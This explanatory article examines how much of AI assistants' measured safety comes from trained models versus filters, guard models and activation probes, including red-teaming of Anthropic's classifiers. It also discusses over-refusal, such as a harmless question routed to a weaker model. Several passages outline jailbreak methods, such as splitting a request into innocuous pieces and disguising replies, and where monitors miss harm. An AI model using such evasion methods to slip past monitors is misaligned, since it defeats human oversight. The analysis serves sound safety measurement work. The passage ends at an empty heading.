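# How much of the measured safety of AI assistants comes from the model and how much from filters

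## The parts of a deployed assistant that can prevent a harmful reply

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a product built around a large language model (LLM), a program that writes a reply by choosing one likely word, or piece of a word, after another. The company that runs the assistant also checks users' accounts, gives the model standing instructions, runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on what users send and what the model writes, and sometimes passes a message to a different model. Each of these measures can prevent a harmful reply. So can the model itself, because its developer has trained it to decline certain requests. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calls the training an internal safeguard and the filters external ones.

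A safety test of the finished product measures the combined effect of all these parts. If today's assistants score better than ChatGPT did at its release in November 2022, the models, the filters, or both may have improved.

Two example messages illustrate this division. In the first, a user asks for a week's worth of texts that will push a classmate into hurting herself. In the second, a user writes that a friend took his own life last month, that he now struggles with self-loathing and thoughts of self-harm, and that he would like some advice. The assistant should refuse the first request and answer the second, although both concern self-harm and use many of the same words. Refusing the second would be an over-refusal, the usual term for declining a harmless request.

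### Before the model writes anything

Account checks are based on a user's record, so they can stop a bully whose earlier conversations revealed the bullying, but not one who has just signed up. Anthropic, which makes Claude, investigates patterns of violations and can warn a user or close an account, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). It also advises businesses that build products on Claude to warn, throttle or suspend customers who repeatedly break the rules.

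The record can also change how later parts of the system respond. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, so its model GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of their cybersecurity requests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The same model applies age-specific limits on subjects including self-harm for users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18, according to its safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An adult wrongly predicted to be under 18 would get these limits too.

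The next part is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's conversation. It can't block a reply itself, because the model reads it together with the user's message and may not follow it. Still, Chu and colleagues found that explicitly telling models to perform a safety check substantially reduced their harmful responses. Providers can also add instructions during a conversation. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the company's software can extend Claude's system prompt to steer the reply. Badly written instructions can also prevent harmless replies. An instruction that forbade all talk of self-harm might stop a bully from using the assistant to encourage it, but would also turn away someone mourning a suicide.

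The input filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that can block the user's text before the model replies. Developers often build one using a moderation endpoint, a service that takes a piece of text and returns scores for categories of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its own. OpenAI took a small GPT model and replaced its final layer with eight small networks, each of which scores one category: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and the most severe forms of the first three.

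The hard part of building the classifier was finding training examples. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the team sampled involved self-harm, so human labellers reading random traffic would have seen mostly harmless text. The team therefore used the current version of the classifier to select texts that scored high, or close to 0.5, where its prediction was uncertain, and sent them to the labellers along with a random sample. They then trained the next version on the labelled texts.

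A classifier trained this way learns accidental patterns in its data. Earlier versions rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, because such words appeared so often in hateful training examples. The classifier also handled typos and disguised spellings poorly, and only about 5% of its training samples were not in English. Context is also a difficulty, because "I will kill you" counts as violence under OpenAI's categories but is an ordinary line in a thriller.

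### How a score becomes a block

OpenAI's endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category. A higher score means greater confidence, though according to Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* the scores should not be read as probabilities. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the filter blocks text that scores above it and lets the rest through.

One example of this choice is Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to businesses. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* describes the filter as a set of classifiers that runs alongside the model and assigns one of four severity levels (safe, low, medium or high) rather than a raw score. By default, Microsoft filters both prompts and replies and blocks anything rated medium or above. Its example of low-severity text about self-harm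 is a plea for advice almost identical to the second user's message. The first user wants text that bullies someone into self-harm, which is rated medium. The default setting should therefore allow the plea and block the bullying. If a customer moves the threshold down to low, the filter blocks both, and the bereaved user gets an error code instead of advice.

This trade is worse than it looks because harmful messages are so rare. At the 0.04% rate from Markov and colleagues, 400 out of a million messages involve self-harm. Suppose a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others (percentages invented for this example). It blocks 360 harmful messages and 9,996 harmless ones. If lowering the threshold raises those rates to 95% and 3%, the filter blocks 20 more harmful messages and almost 20,000 more harmless ones.

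Recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter catches, has risen from 90% to 95%, but precision, the share of blocked texts that really were harmful, has dropped from about 3.5% to 1.3%. A better classifier improves this tradeoff, but someone still has to choose a balance between the two. For Astra, OpenAI chose a cautious balance and warned users that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

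According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, the filters for its Gemini models are also classifiers that run on the provider's servers, separately from the model. They block text based on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although most people would consider the second sentence more severe.

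Google has loosened the default filters for developers who build on Gemini. In July 2024 the default was to block anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. By November 2025 the listed default for newer stable models was to block nothing in most categories, and by October 2026 the adjustable filters were off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later. Google attributes this to "the model's inherent safety" but gives no supporting figures. Protections against what it calls core harms, such as content that endangers children, stay on regardless of the developer's settings.

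### The model

A message that passes the input filter reaches the model. A model trained only to continue text has not been trained to treat the bully's request differently from a request for a birthday poem. Developers change that in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example conversations, including some where it should refuse, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make similar replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights to favor replies that the second scores highly. Some developers score replies against written rules as well. They also employ red teams, testers who look for requests that still produce harmful replies, and train the model on what the testers find. For Astra,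 OpenAI got some of this training material from other models instructed to write attacks.

Training has to cover users in distress as well as users who want to hurt others. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond in situations involving self-harm, so that it would not simply refuse to engage.

Training makes refusal very probable for requests that resemble the ones in the training data, and less reliably so for requests that arrive in another form. To test one such form, Chu and colleagues gave nine models harmless tasks, such as translating or summarising, to carry out on harmful texts. When the task was translation, 51% of the texts, averaged over the models, led to a harmful response. The models differed widely. Out of nine tasks, Llama 3 produced a harmful response on 0.18 on average and Qwen3 on 3.94.

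A bully who writes abusive messages himself and asks a model to translate them into Spanish may well get the translation. Whether that is a failure depends partly on who is asking, since a school investigating the bullying might need the same translation. But a model that refuses to write such messages and agrees to translate them has learned to refuse a type of task, and it can still produce harmful text when the user supplies the harmful content.

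### After the model has written a reply

The output filter checks the reply before the user sees it and can withhold what the model should have refused to write. It can catch harmful replies that the input filter would let through, because the input filter checks only the user's question. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a safe question, and the assistant tells him to go to the zoo and steal one.

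Llama Guard, which the team built at Meta, is a guard model: a language model trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. Its input has four parts:

- a written policy with numbered categories of harm;
- an instruction to judge either the user's side or the assistant's side;
- the conversation;
- the format that the verdict should take.

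The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the violated categories on a second line. The probability it assigns to that first word is the score, so a developer can set a threshold on it, as with a moderation endpoint. Because the policy is part of the input, a developer can also change the rules by rewriting them, without retraining the model.

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's endpoint by average precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is a perfect score. On prompts from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's endpoint 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's categories described in its instructions, Llama Guard scored slightly lower than the endpoint, 0.847 against 0.856, but rose to 0.872 when the team added a few worked examples. Much of the large gap on Meta's test set probably reflects whose definition of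 harm the labellers used. The 0.945 also depends on nearly half of the prompts in that set being harmful, and precision would be far lower in traffic where harm is as rare as Markov and colleagues found it.

Guard models have weaknesses too. Llama Guard was fine-tuned only on English data, and because it is a language model, cleverly written text may cause it to misclassify that text. When Chu and colleagues mixed harmful text with longer harmless text, the detection rate of four external safeguards fell by at least 25 percentage points.

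Filters also delay replies. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, depending on the guard model. Anthropic reduces the delay by using a light classifier for most conversations and activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal states instead of its text.

A provider that flags a message can use a fallback, passing the request to a different, usually less capable, model instead of returning an error. The user still gets a reply, so a false alarm disrupts the user less than an outright block would, though it can be just as unreasonable. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?", put to Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, triggered a switch to a weaker model. With a fallback, the safety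 of the reply also depends on the second model's training.

### What a safety score measures

A model's disposition is what its trained weights tend to do across many prompts, with no filter and no added instructions. Testers can't read it directly from the weights, so they estimate it from the model's replies to a set of prompts. They may measure the harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful requests where the reply gives no help with the harm, or the attack success rate, which is the share of deliberate attempts to obtain a forbidden result that succeed.

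Such a count is a model-only score if the testers ran the model without a system prompt, filters or fallback, and a deployed-system score if they tested the product as users get it, with every safeguard running. OpenAI ran Astra's main safety benchmarks "without system-level safeguards", so those results are close to model-only scores. It also chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use.

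The two kinds of score can change independently. If a business on Azure changes its filter threshold from medium to low, its assistant will block more harmful messages, and its deployed-system score may well rise even though the model's weights are unchanged. A safer product is therefore evidence of successful training only to the extent that the model itself changed.

The division also matters to users in practice because a customer can weaken a filter with a setting. Microsoft lets businesses configure all of its default policies, and Gemini's adjustable filters are off by default. When a product's filters are weakened or off, whether the bully gets his messages depends mostly on the model's disposition.

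## How to divide the credit for an improvement

Suppose a company retrains its assistant's model and adds an output filter, and the assistant then gives fewer harmful replies. Dividing the credit between the two changes takes simple arithmetic, but the result depends on choices that measurement can't settle.

### The harm rate of a filtered model

When an output filter can only block, the system's harm rate, meaning the share of harmful prompts for which a harmful reply reaches the user, is a product:

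system harm rate = model's harm rate × share of its harmful replies that the filter misses

If a model gives harmful replies to 20% of harmful prompts and the filter misses 20% of those replies, the system's harm rate is 20% × 20% = 4%. The same calculation works for an input filter, as long as its miss rate is measured only on the prompts to which the model would have given a harmful reply, because blocking a prompt that the model would have refused anyway doesn't change the harm rate.

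The filter's miss share can depend on the model it is paired with, so a developer can't safely measure it once and reuse it for the next model. A message with obvious signs of harm is easy for both the model and the filter to catch. Once a developer has trained the model to refuse the obvious requests, the remaining harmful replies come from harder cases, and the filter will probably miss a larger share of them. Reusing the miss share would be safe if the two safeguards failed independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets the same condition for multiplying the miss rates of several layers of defence.

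The best evidence for this comes from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026). Karne put 647 harmful requests, each in several wordings, to the open model Gemma-4-31B, sampled eight replies to each, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Seven monitors then judged the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless messages. On the wordings that the model answered most often, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests that the model refused and only 4% of those it answered. The guard that let the fewest through, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones.

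With the total false alarm rate held at 1%, no pair of monitors that blocked a request when either flagged it did better than the best single monitor. Karne tested only input monitors, and compared different requests to one model instead of comparing an old model with its successor. The results therefore support the explanation but don't show how much the miss share changes from one release to the next.

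Output filters have particular trouble with mild harm. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set of replies at four levels of severity, which are roughly: discussion of a harmful topic, general instructions, detailed instructions, and instructions that someone could act on at once. Llama Guard 3 detected 10% of the replies at the lowest level, 46% at the second, 77% at the third and 75% at the highest. At those rates, if retraining changed a model's harmful replies from detailed instructions to general ones, the same filter would miss 54% of them instead of 23%. The missed replies would also be less harmful, but a simple count of harmful replies would not show that.

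Some direct evidence suggests that a guard's accuracy depends on which model wrote the replies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compares nine guards on ten models' replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It uses F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Llama Guard 3 scored 91.2 on replies from a model called Starling and 60.0 on replies from Meta's Llama 2, and eight of the nine guards scored lowest on Llama 2's replies. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 33 to 69 replies per model and because F1 tends to fall when fewer of the replies are harmful. Still, a developer who wants the miss share for a new model should measure it on that model's replies.

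### One improvement, two orders

In an invented example, the old model alone gives harmful replies to 20% of harmful prompts and the new one to 5%. A filter cuts these rates to 4% and 2%.

| | No filter | With filter | Share the filter misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| New model | 5% | 2% | 40% |

The harm rate falls by 18 percentage points, from 20% to 2%, when the company switches from the old model without a filter to the new model with one. If we count the model first, it gets 15 of those points (20 to 5) and the filter gets the other 3 (5 to 2). If we count the filter first, it gets 16 points (20 to 4) and the model gets 2 (4 to 2). The model's share of the credit is therefore 83% or 11%, depending on the order, even though the measurements are the same.

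This happens because the two changes overlap. The new model alone would have cut the harm rate by 15 points and the filter alone by 16, which add up to 31, but together they cut it by only 18. The 13-point difference is counted twice, and whichever change comes first in the calculation gets the credit for it. The training team could therefore honestly report a 15-point cut, and the filter team a 16-point cut.

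Epidemiologists have the same problem when they divide cases of a disease among its causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites a study in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%. Dust gets 10.0% if it is counted after smoking, and would probably get more if it were counted first, since some smokers also breathe dust at work. Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging each cause's share over every possible order.

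For the assistant, the average gives the model (15 + 2) / 2 = 8.5 points and the filter (3 + 16) / 2 = 9.5 points, which add up to 18. This average is the Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1951 as a way to divide the gains of a group of players who cooperate. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- the shares add up to the total;
- players who contribute equally get equal shares;
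- a player who never changes the result gets nothing;
- when the group plays two games, each player's share of the combined gain is the sum of the shares from each game.

The number of orders grows quickly with the number of parts. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* gives it as m! for m factors. A company that changes its model, system prompt, input filter and output filter has 24 orders to average over and 16 combinations to test.

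The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share credit, but the 8.5 points it gives isn't the effect of any action the company could take. Switching off the filter today would raise the harm rate by 3 points, from 2% to 5%. If the company would have added the filter anyway, retraining the model lowered the rate by only 2 points. For a business that runs the assistant without filters, retraining lowered it by 15 points.

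### Points or ratios

The split also depends on whether we measure the improvement in points or as a ratio. In the example, the harm rate fell tenfold, from 20% to 2%. If we count the model first, it cut the rate by a factor of 4 and the filter cut it by a further factor of 2.5. If we count the filter first, it cut the rate by a factor of 5 and the model cut it by a further factor of 2. Because ratios multiply, we use logarithms to turn them into shares. The model's share is log 4 / log 10, or 60%, if it is counted first and log 2 / log 10, or 30%, if it is counted second.

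| Model's share of the credit | Model first | Filter first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In points | 83% | 11% | 47% |
| In ratios | 60% | 30% | 45% |

The two averages are close in this example, but they can differ more. If the new model only halves the harm rate, from 20% to 10%, and the filter misses just 1% of either model's harmful replies, the model's average share of the improvement is 25% when measured in percentage points and 13% when measured in ratios.

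Medical researchers use the same four-way comparison to test two treatments at once, giving some patients treatment A, some treatment B, some both and some neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a formula for the interaction between the treatments on each scale. In points, the interaction is the rate with both changes, minus each of the two rates with only one change, plus the rate with neither. For the assistant, that is 2 − 5 − 4 + 20 = 13, the same overlap as before. An interaction of zero would mean that the two effects add up.

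In ratios, the interaction is (2 × 20) / (5 × 4) = 2, where 1 would mean that the effects multiply. The system's harm rate is twice the 1% it would have been if the filter had missed only 20% of the new model's harmful replies, as it did with the old model's. With a rate of 1%, the model would get a factor of 4 and the filter a factor of 5, whichever came first. The order would still matter in points, because the model would get 15 points if it came first and 3 if it came second.

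Neither scale is the correct one. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical research, explains both and warns that neither indicates a particular biological mechanism. Points are more useful for estimating how many harmful replies a change prevented, while ratios are more useful for comparing changes that started from very different harm rates.

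### Why it takes four measurements

Calculating the split in both orders requires all four harm rates in the example. Suppose a company publishes only the old model's rate without a filter (20%) and the new product's rate with one (2%). Readers can tell that the product became safer, but they can't divide the credit. If the company also publishes the new model's rate without a filter (5%), readers can calculate only the model-first split.

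The 4% is the number most likely to be missing, because the company may never have sold the old model with the new filter. Testers who saved the old model's replies can still get this number fairly easily by running the new filter over them. This method is less reliable for long conversations, where blocking one reply changes what the user types next.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an estimated 65% drop in the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of the company's guidelines. OpenAI had introduced an improved model and additional safeguards over the same period, so we can't tell from that figure how much of the drop came from each.

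The old product may already have had a filter. The four measurements are then of the old and new models, each with the old filter and with the new one. Suppose, in the invented example, that an older filter had cut the old model's harm rate to 8% and would have cut the new model's to 3%. The product's harm rate now falls from 8% to 2%, an improvement of 6 points instead of 18. On average, the model gets 3.5 of these points and the change of filter 2.5. The model's share has risen from 47% to 58%, although neither model has changed from the earlier example. If the company had kept the new filter throughout, the rate would have gone from 4% to 2%, and the model would get all the credit for the 2-point improvement.

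The choice of starting point can greatly change how the credit is divided. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition among better algorithms, more computing power and more data. Algorithms got 70.6% of the credit for the improvement between two well-known systems, AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, but only 24.9% between ResNeXt-101 and a later system, BiT-L. The division of credit for improvements in AI assistants since 2022 could vary just as much depending on which products are compared.

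Two recent OpenAI models illustrate the difficulty when filters are already in place. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly improved the safeguards around the model, partly by adding activation probes. For GPT-6 Astra, it did further work on the model itself and also improved how the safeguards handled context across conversations. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. Assuming every non-refusal is harmful, the deployed product's harm rate fell by the same factor only if the filters miss the same share of harmful replies from both models. Karne's results suggest that the filters may well miss a larger share of Astra's.

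### The choice of prompts

All these rates depend on which prompts the testers use. The table below, again with invented numbers, applies the same two models and the same filter to three sets of prompts. The first row repeats the earlier example, in which users openly ask for something harmful. The attacks in the second row get past both models about equally often, but the filter recognises most of the resulting harmful replies. The last row covers sensitive messages from real users. The danger there is a careless reply, which the filter seldom recognises as harmful.

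| Prompts | Old model | Old model with filter | New model | New model with filter | Model's average share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | 20% | 4% | 5% | 2% | 47% |
| Deliberate attacks | 60% | 12% | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| Sensitive messages in real traffic | 5% | 4% | 1% | 0.8% | 86% |

Someone who tested only the attacks would credit the filter with nearly all of the improvement, while someone who sampled real traffic would credit the model instead.

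The split depends on the kind of harmful prompt, but the rarity of harmful prompts in real traffic doesn't by itself change it. If one prompt in 2,500 is harmful and the rest never lead to harm, all four harm rates shrink by the same factor, so the shares stay the same.

The filter's position also matters when a test includes attacks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports F1 scores on WildGuard, a benchmark that includes attacks, of 95.9 for a guard that judges prompts and 71.9 for one that judges replies. The prompt guard flagged attacks easily, while the reply guard had trouble finding harmful replies. The scores aren't directly comparable because the guards had different tasks, but an input filter might well get more of the credit on such a test than an output filter would.

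OpenAI's 2025 update shows that the size of a gain can vary with the prompts used to measure it. For conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, OpenAI estimated that inadequate replies became 65% less common in real traffic. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of adequate replies rose from 27% to 92%, so inadequate ones fell by 89%. For self-harm, the reduction was slightly smaller on the difficult set (61%) than in real traffic (65%). The estimates for real traffic are uncertain because these conversations are rare. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts in about 0.05% of messages.

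Difficult tests can also favour the new model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, the company built its new mental-health tests around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. An old model will score low on a collection of its own failures. Because a model's replies vary between attempts, some of those failures may have been due to chance, so testers should run the old model again before comparing it with the new one.

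When both models score close to 100% on an easy test, there is almost no measured improvement to divide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card explains that recent models did almost perfectly on the company's standard set of forbidden requests, so the set no longer registered small improvements.

### What a blocking filter can and can't change

Adding a filter that only blocks can't raise the harm rate or lower the over-refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 3% of harmless requests and a filter blocks 1% of the other 97%. Together they refuse 3.97% of harmless requests. A filter that blocked no harmless requests would leave the figure at 3%.

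Changes in over-refusal can help show where an improvement came from. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Adding a blocking filter can't produce both changes, but replacing an existing filter with a more accurate one or improving the system prompt could. If OpenAI ran this comparison without system-level safeguards, as it did for Astra's main benchmarks, the improvement most likely came from the model.

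The model's own harm rate also limits what a filter can contribute. If a model gives harmful replies to 5% of harmful prompts, a filter can lower that rate by at most 5 percentage points. A blocking filter also cannot improve a reply that is safe but unhelpful. If it blocks the bereaved man's message, a test that counts only harmful replies will score the block as a success.

A fallback, by contrast, can make a reply better or worse. In the invented example, the new model would answer 5 of 100 harmful prompts harmfully. Suppose an input classifier flags 60 of the prompts, including 3 of those 5, and sends them to a second model. If the second model gives harmful replies to 1% of the prompts it receives, the system's harm rate is 2% + 0.6% = 2.6%, lower than the new model's 5% on its own. If it gives harmful replies to 10%, the system's rate is 2% + 6% = 8%, and the product would be safer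 without the fallback. Most of the extra harm would come from prompts that the new model would have refused.

Companies also use fallbacks to give users better replies. In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a system that would send sensitive and emotional messages to models designed to handle them with extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025). A good fallback of this kind could give the bereaved man a more helpful answer than the default model would.

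There is some evidence that routing can improve safety and helpfulness together. *PrimeGuard* (2024) describes a method that routes requests and gives the model instructions for handling them. With the open model Mixtral-8x22B, the method raised the share of safe replies from 60.8% to 97.0% and the average helpfulness score slightly, from 4.170 to 4.285.

When a fallback gives a better reply, the credit is hard to divide between the classifier that picked out the message and the second model that answered it. If neither would have improved the reply without the other, a calculation that adds them one at a time gives all the credit to whichever is added second. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each gets half.

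## Experiments that switch a filter on and off around one model

The most direct way to measure what a filter adds is to send the same prompts to the same model with the filter on and with it off. Apart from chance variation in the model's replies, any difference in the results comes from the filter. Anthropic ran a well-known experiment of this kind with filters meant to block information about chemical weapons.

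### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the filters. The team started with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English that sets out permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The list needs both kinds of rule because a classifier trained only on forbidden content might flag anything to do with chemistry.

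The team then used the rules to prompt a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to help users but not to refuse harmful requests. The model generated questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translated and paraphrased these texts and added known jailbreaks to them, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. It also added a large pool of harmless conversations to reduce false alarms.

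The team used this data to fine-tune copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, into an input classifier and an output classifier. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier scores how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, based on the text so far. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

Anthropic had also tried training the model itself to resist the attacks that red teams found. In preliminary experiments, the refusals it learned in one setting, such as ordinary text, didn't reliably carry over to others, such as computer code. That was one reason the team turned to classifiers.

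### The model stopped 14% of the attacks

The classifiers guarded a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). To test them, the team wrote ten questions about chemical weapons and combined jailbreak techniques to produce thousands of attacks. The main test used 5,681 attacks built from techniques the team had left out when altering the training data. An attack counted as successful if the reply answered the question and covered at least a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer.

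The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's later summary. The model alone therefore stopped 14% of the attacks, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest.

The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The refusal rate rose more for questions about chemistry.

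The 14% is a poor guide to how much harm the model prevents in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to defeat safety training. The techniques came from published jailbreaks and Anthropic's red teams, and the set contained none of the plain requests that models learn to refuse most reliably. The team also removed any attack that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This was sensible, since a garbled prompt that no model can answer can't test a safeguard, but it left only attacks that could work.

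A different mix of messages would give a very different result, even with the same model and classifiers. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 harmful messages are plain requests, of which the model refuses 98%, and the other 100 are attacks like those in Anthropic's test (the mix and the 98% are invented). The model stops 882 plain requests and 14 attacks, or 896 in all. If the classifiers catch 95% of the remaining 104, they stop another 99. The model then accounts for about 90% of the messages stopped.

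### Attacks written by people

Sharma and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the classifiers against human attackers. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gave. Anthropic's later summary, however, counts one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty program. The early version was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

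The team then ran a random sample of the participants' prompts through four versions of the system.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

If we count safety training first, it accounts for 2 of the 15.5 points of improvement, and the classifiers account for the other 13.5. We can't calculate the split with the classifiers counted first, because Sharma and colleagues don't report results for the helpful-only model with the classifiers.

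The safety-trained model gave in to 86% of the attacks in the automated test but only 14% of the participants' attacks. The second figure is lower because many participants had reworded the questions so heavily that even the helpful-only model didn't give a harmful answer. Of the participants' attacks that did work on the helpful-only model, roughly seven in eight also worked on the safety-trained one, which is close to the automated test's 86%. In both tests, safety training did little against people who were trying to get around it. The participants had been attacking a system that already contained a safety-trained model, so they had reason to abandon any approach it refused.

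### A filter that reads both sides

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around Anthropic's first system. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, and others got the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

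The first system was vulnerable because its output classifier read the reply without the prompt. The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then continuously checks the prompt and reply together as the model writes. This made the safeguards use about 50% more compute than the first system.

To reduce computation, the team added a smaller classifier that screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the stronger classifier, which made the final decision. A false alarm by the smaller classifier only added some computation, so the team could set it to flag exchanges freely. With other efficiency improvements, this two-stage system used less than a fifth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone.

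### Activation probes

The team then replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of the probe's weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding values of *w* and *b* that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. It doesn't change the guarded model's weights.

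According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to study what information a model's internal states contain, and only later as safety monitors. The main advantage of probes is that they add little computation, because the model has to compute its internal states anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

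Training a probe to work during a reply is harder than the formula suggests. The labels in the training data apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes:

- They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual word couldn't trigger a block.
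- They weighted each position in the text in proportion to exp(z/τ), where *z* is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions with low scores then count for almost nothing, and a confident false alarm counts for a lot.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the attack success rate was about 1.4% with the probe alone, almost as low as with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the scores of a probe and a classifier worked better than using either alone or averaging two classifiers, because a probe and a classifier shared fewer mistakes than two classifiers did. The team chose the weights for these averages on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well. Karne's pairs of monitors brought no gain, but they blocked a request whenever either monitor flagged it instead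 of averaging their scores.

### How much better the successor is

In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier. Anthropic tried the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. The team defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

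| System | Model it guarded | Cost relative to first system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

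The fall in cost is large and hard to dispute, but the fall in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's figure suggests. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the original paper. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first type of system and measured it on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

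The evidence that the final system is harder to break is encouraging but limited. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If each attempt had the same small, independent chance of success, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the final system were no harder to break. The bounty hunters may also have been less skilled than the best attackers. They found no attack that made the two-stage system answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would, but experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it.

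### Llama Guard 3 on and off

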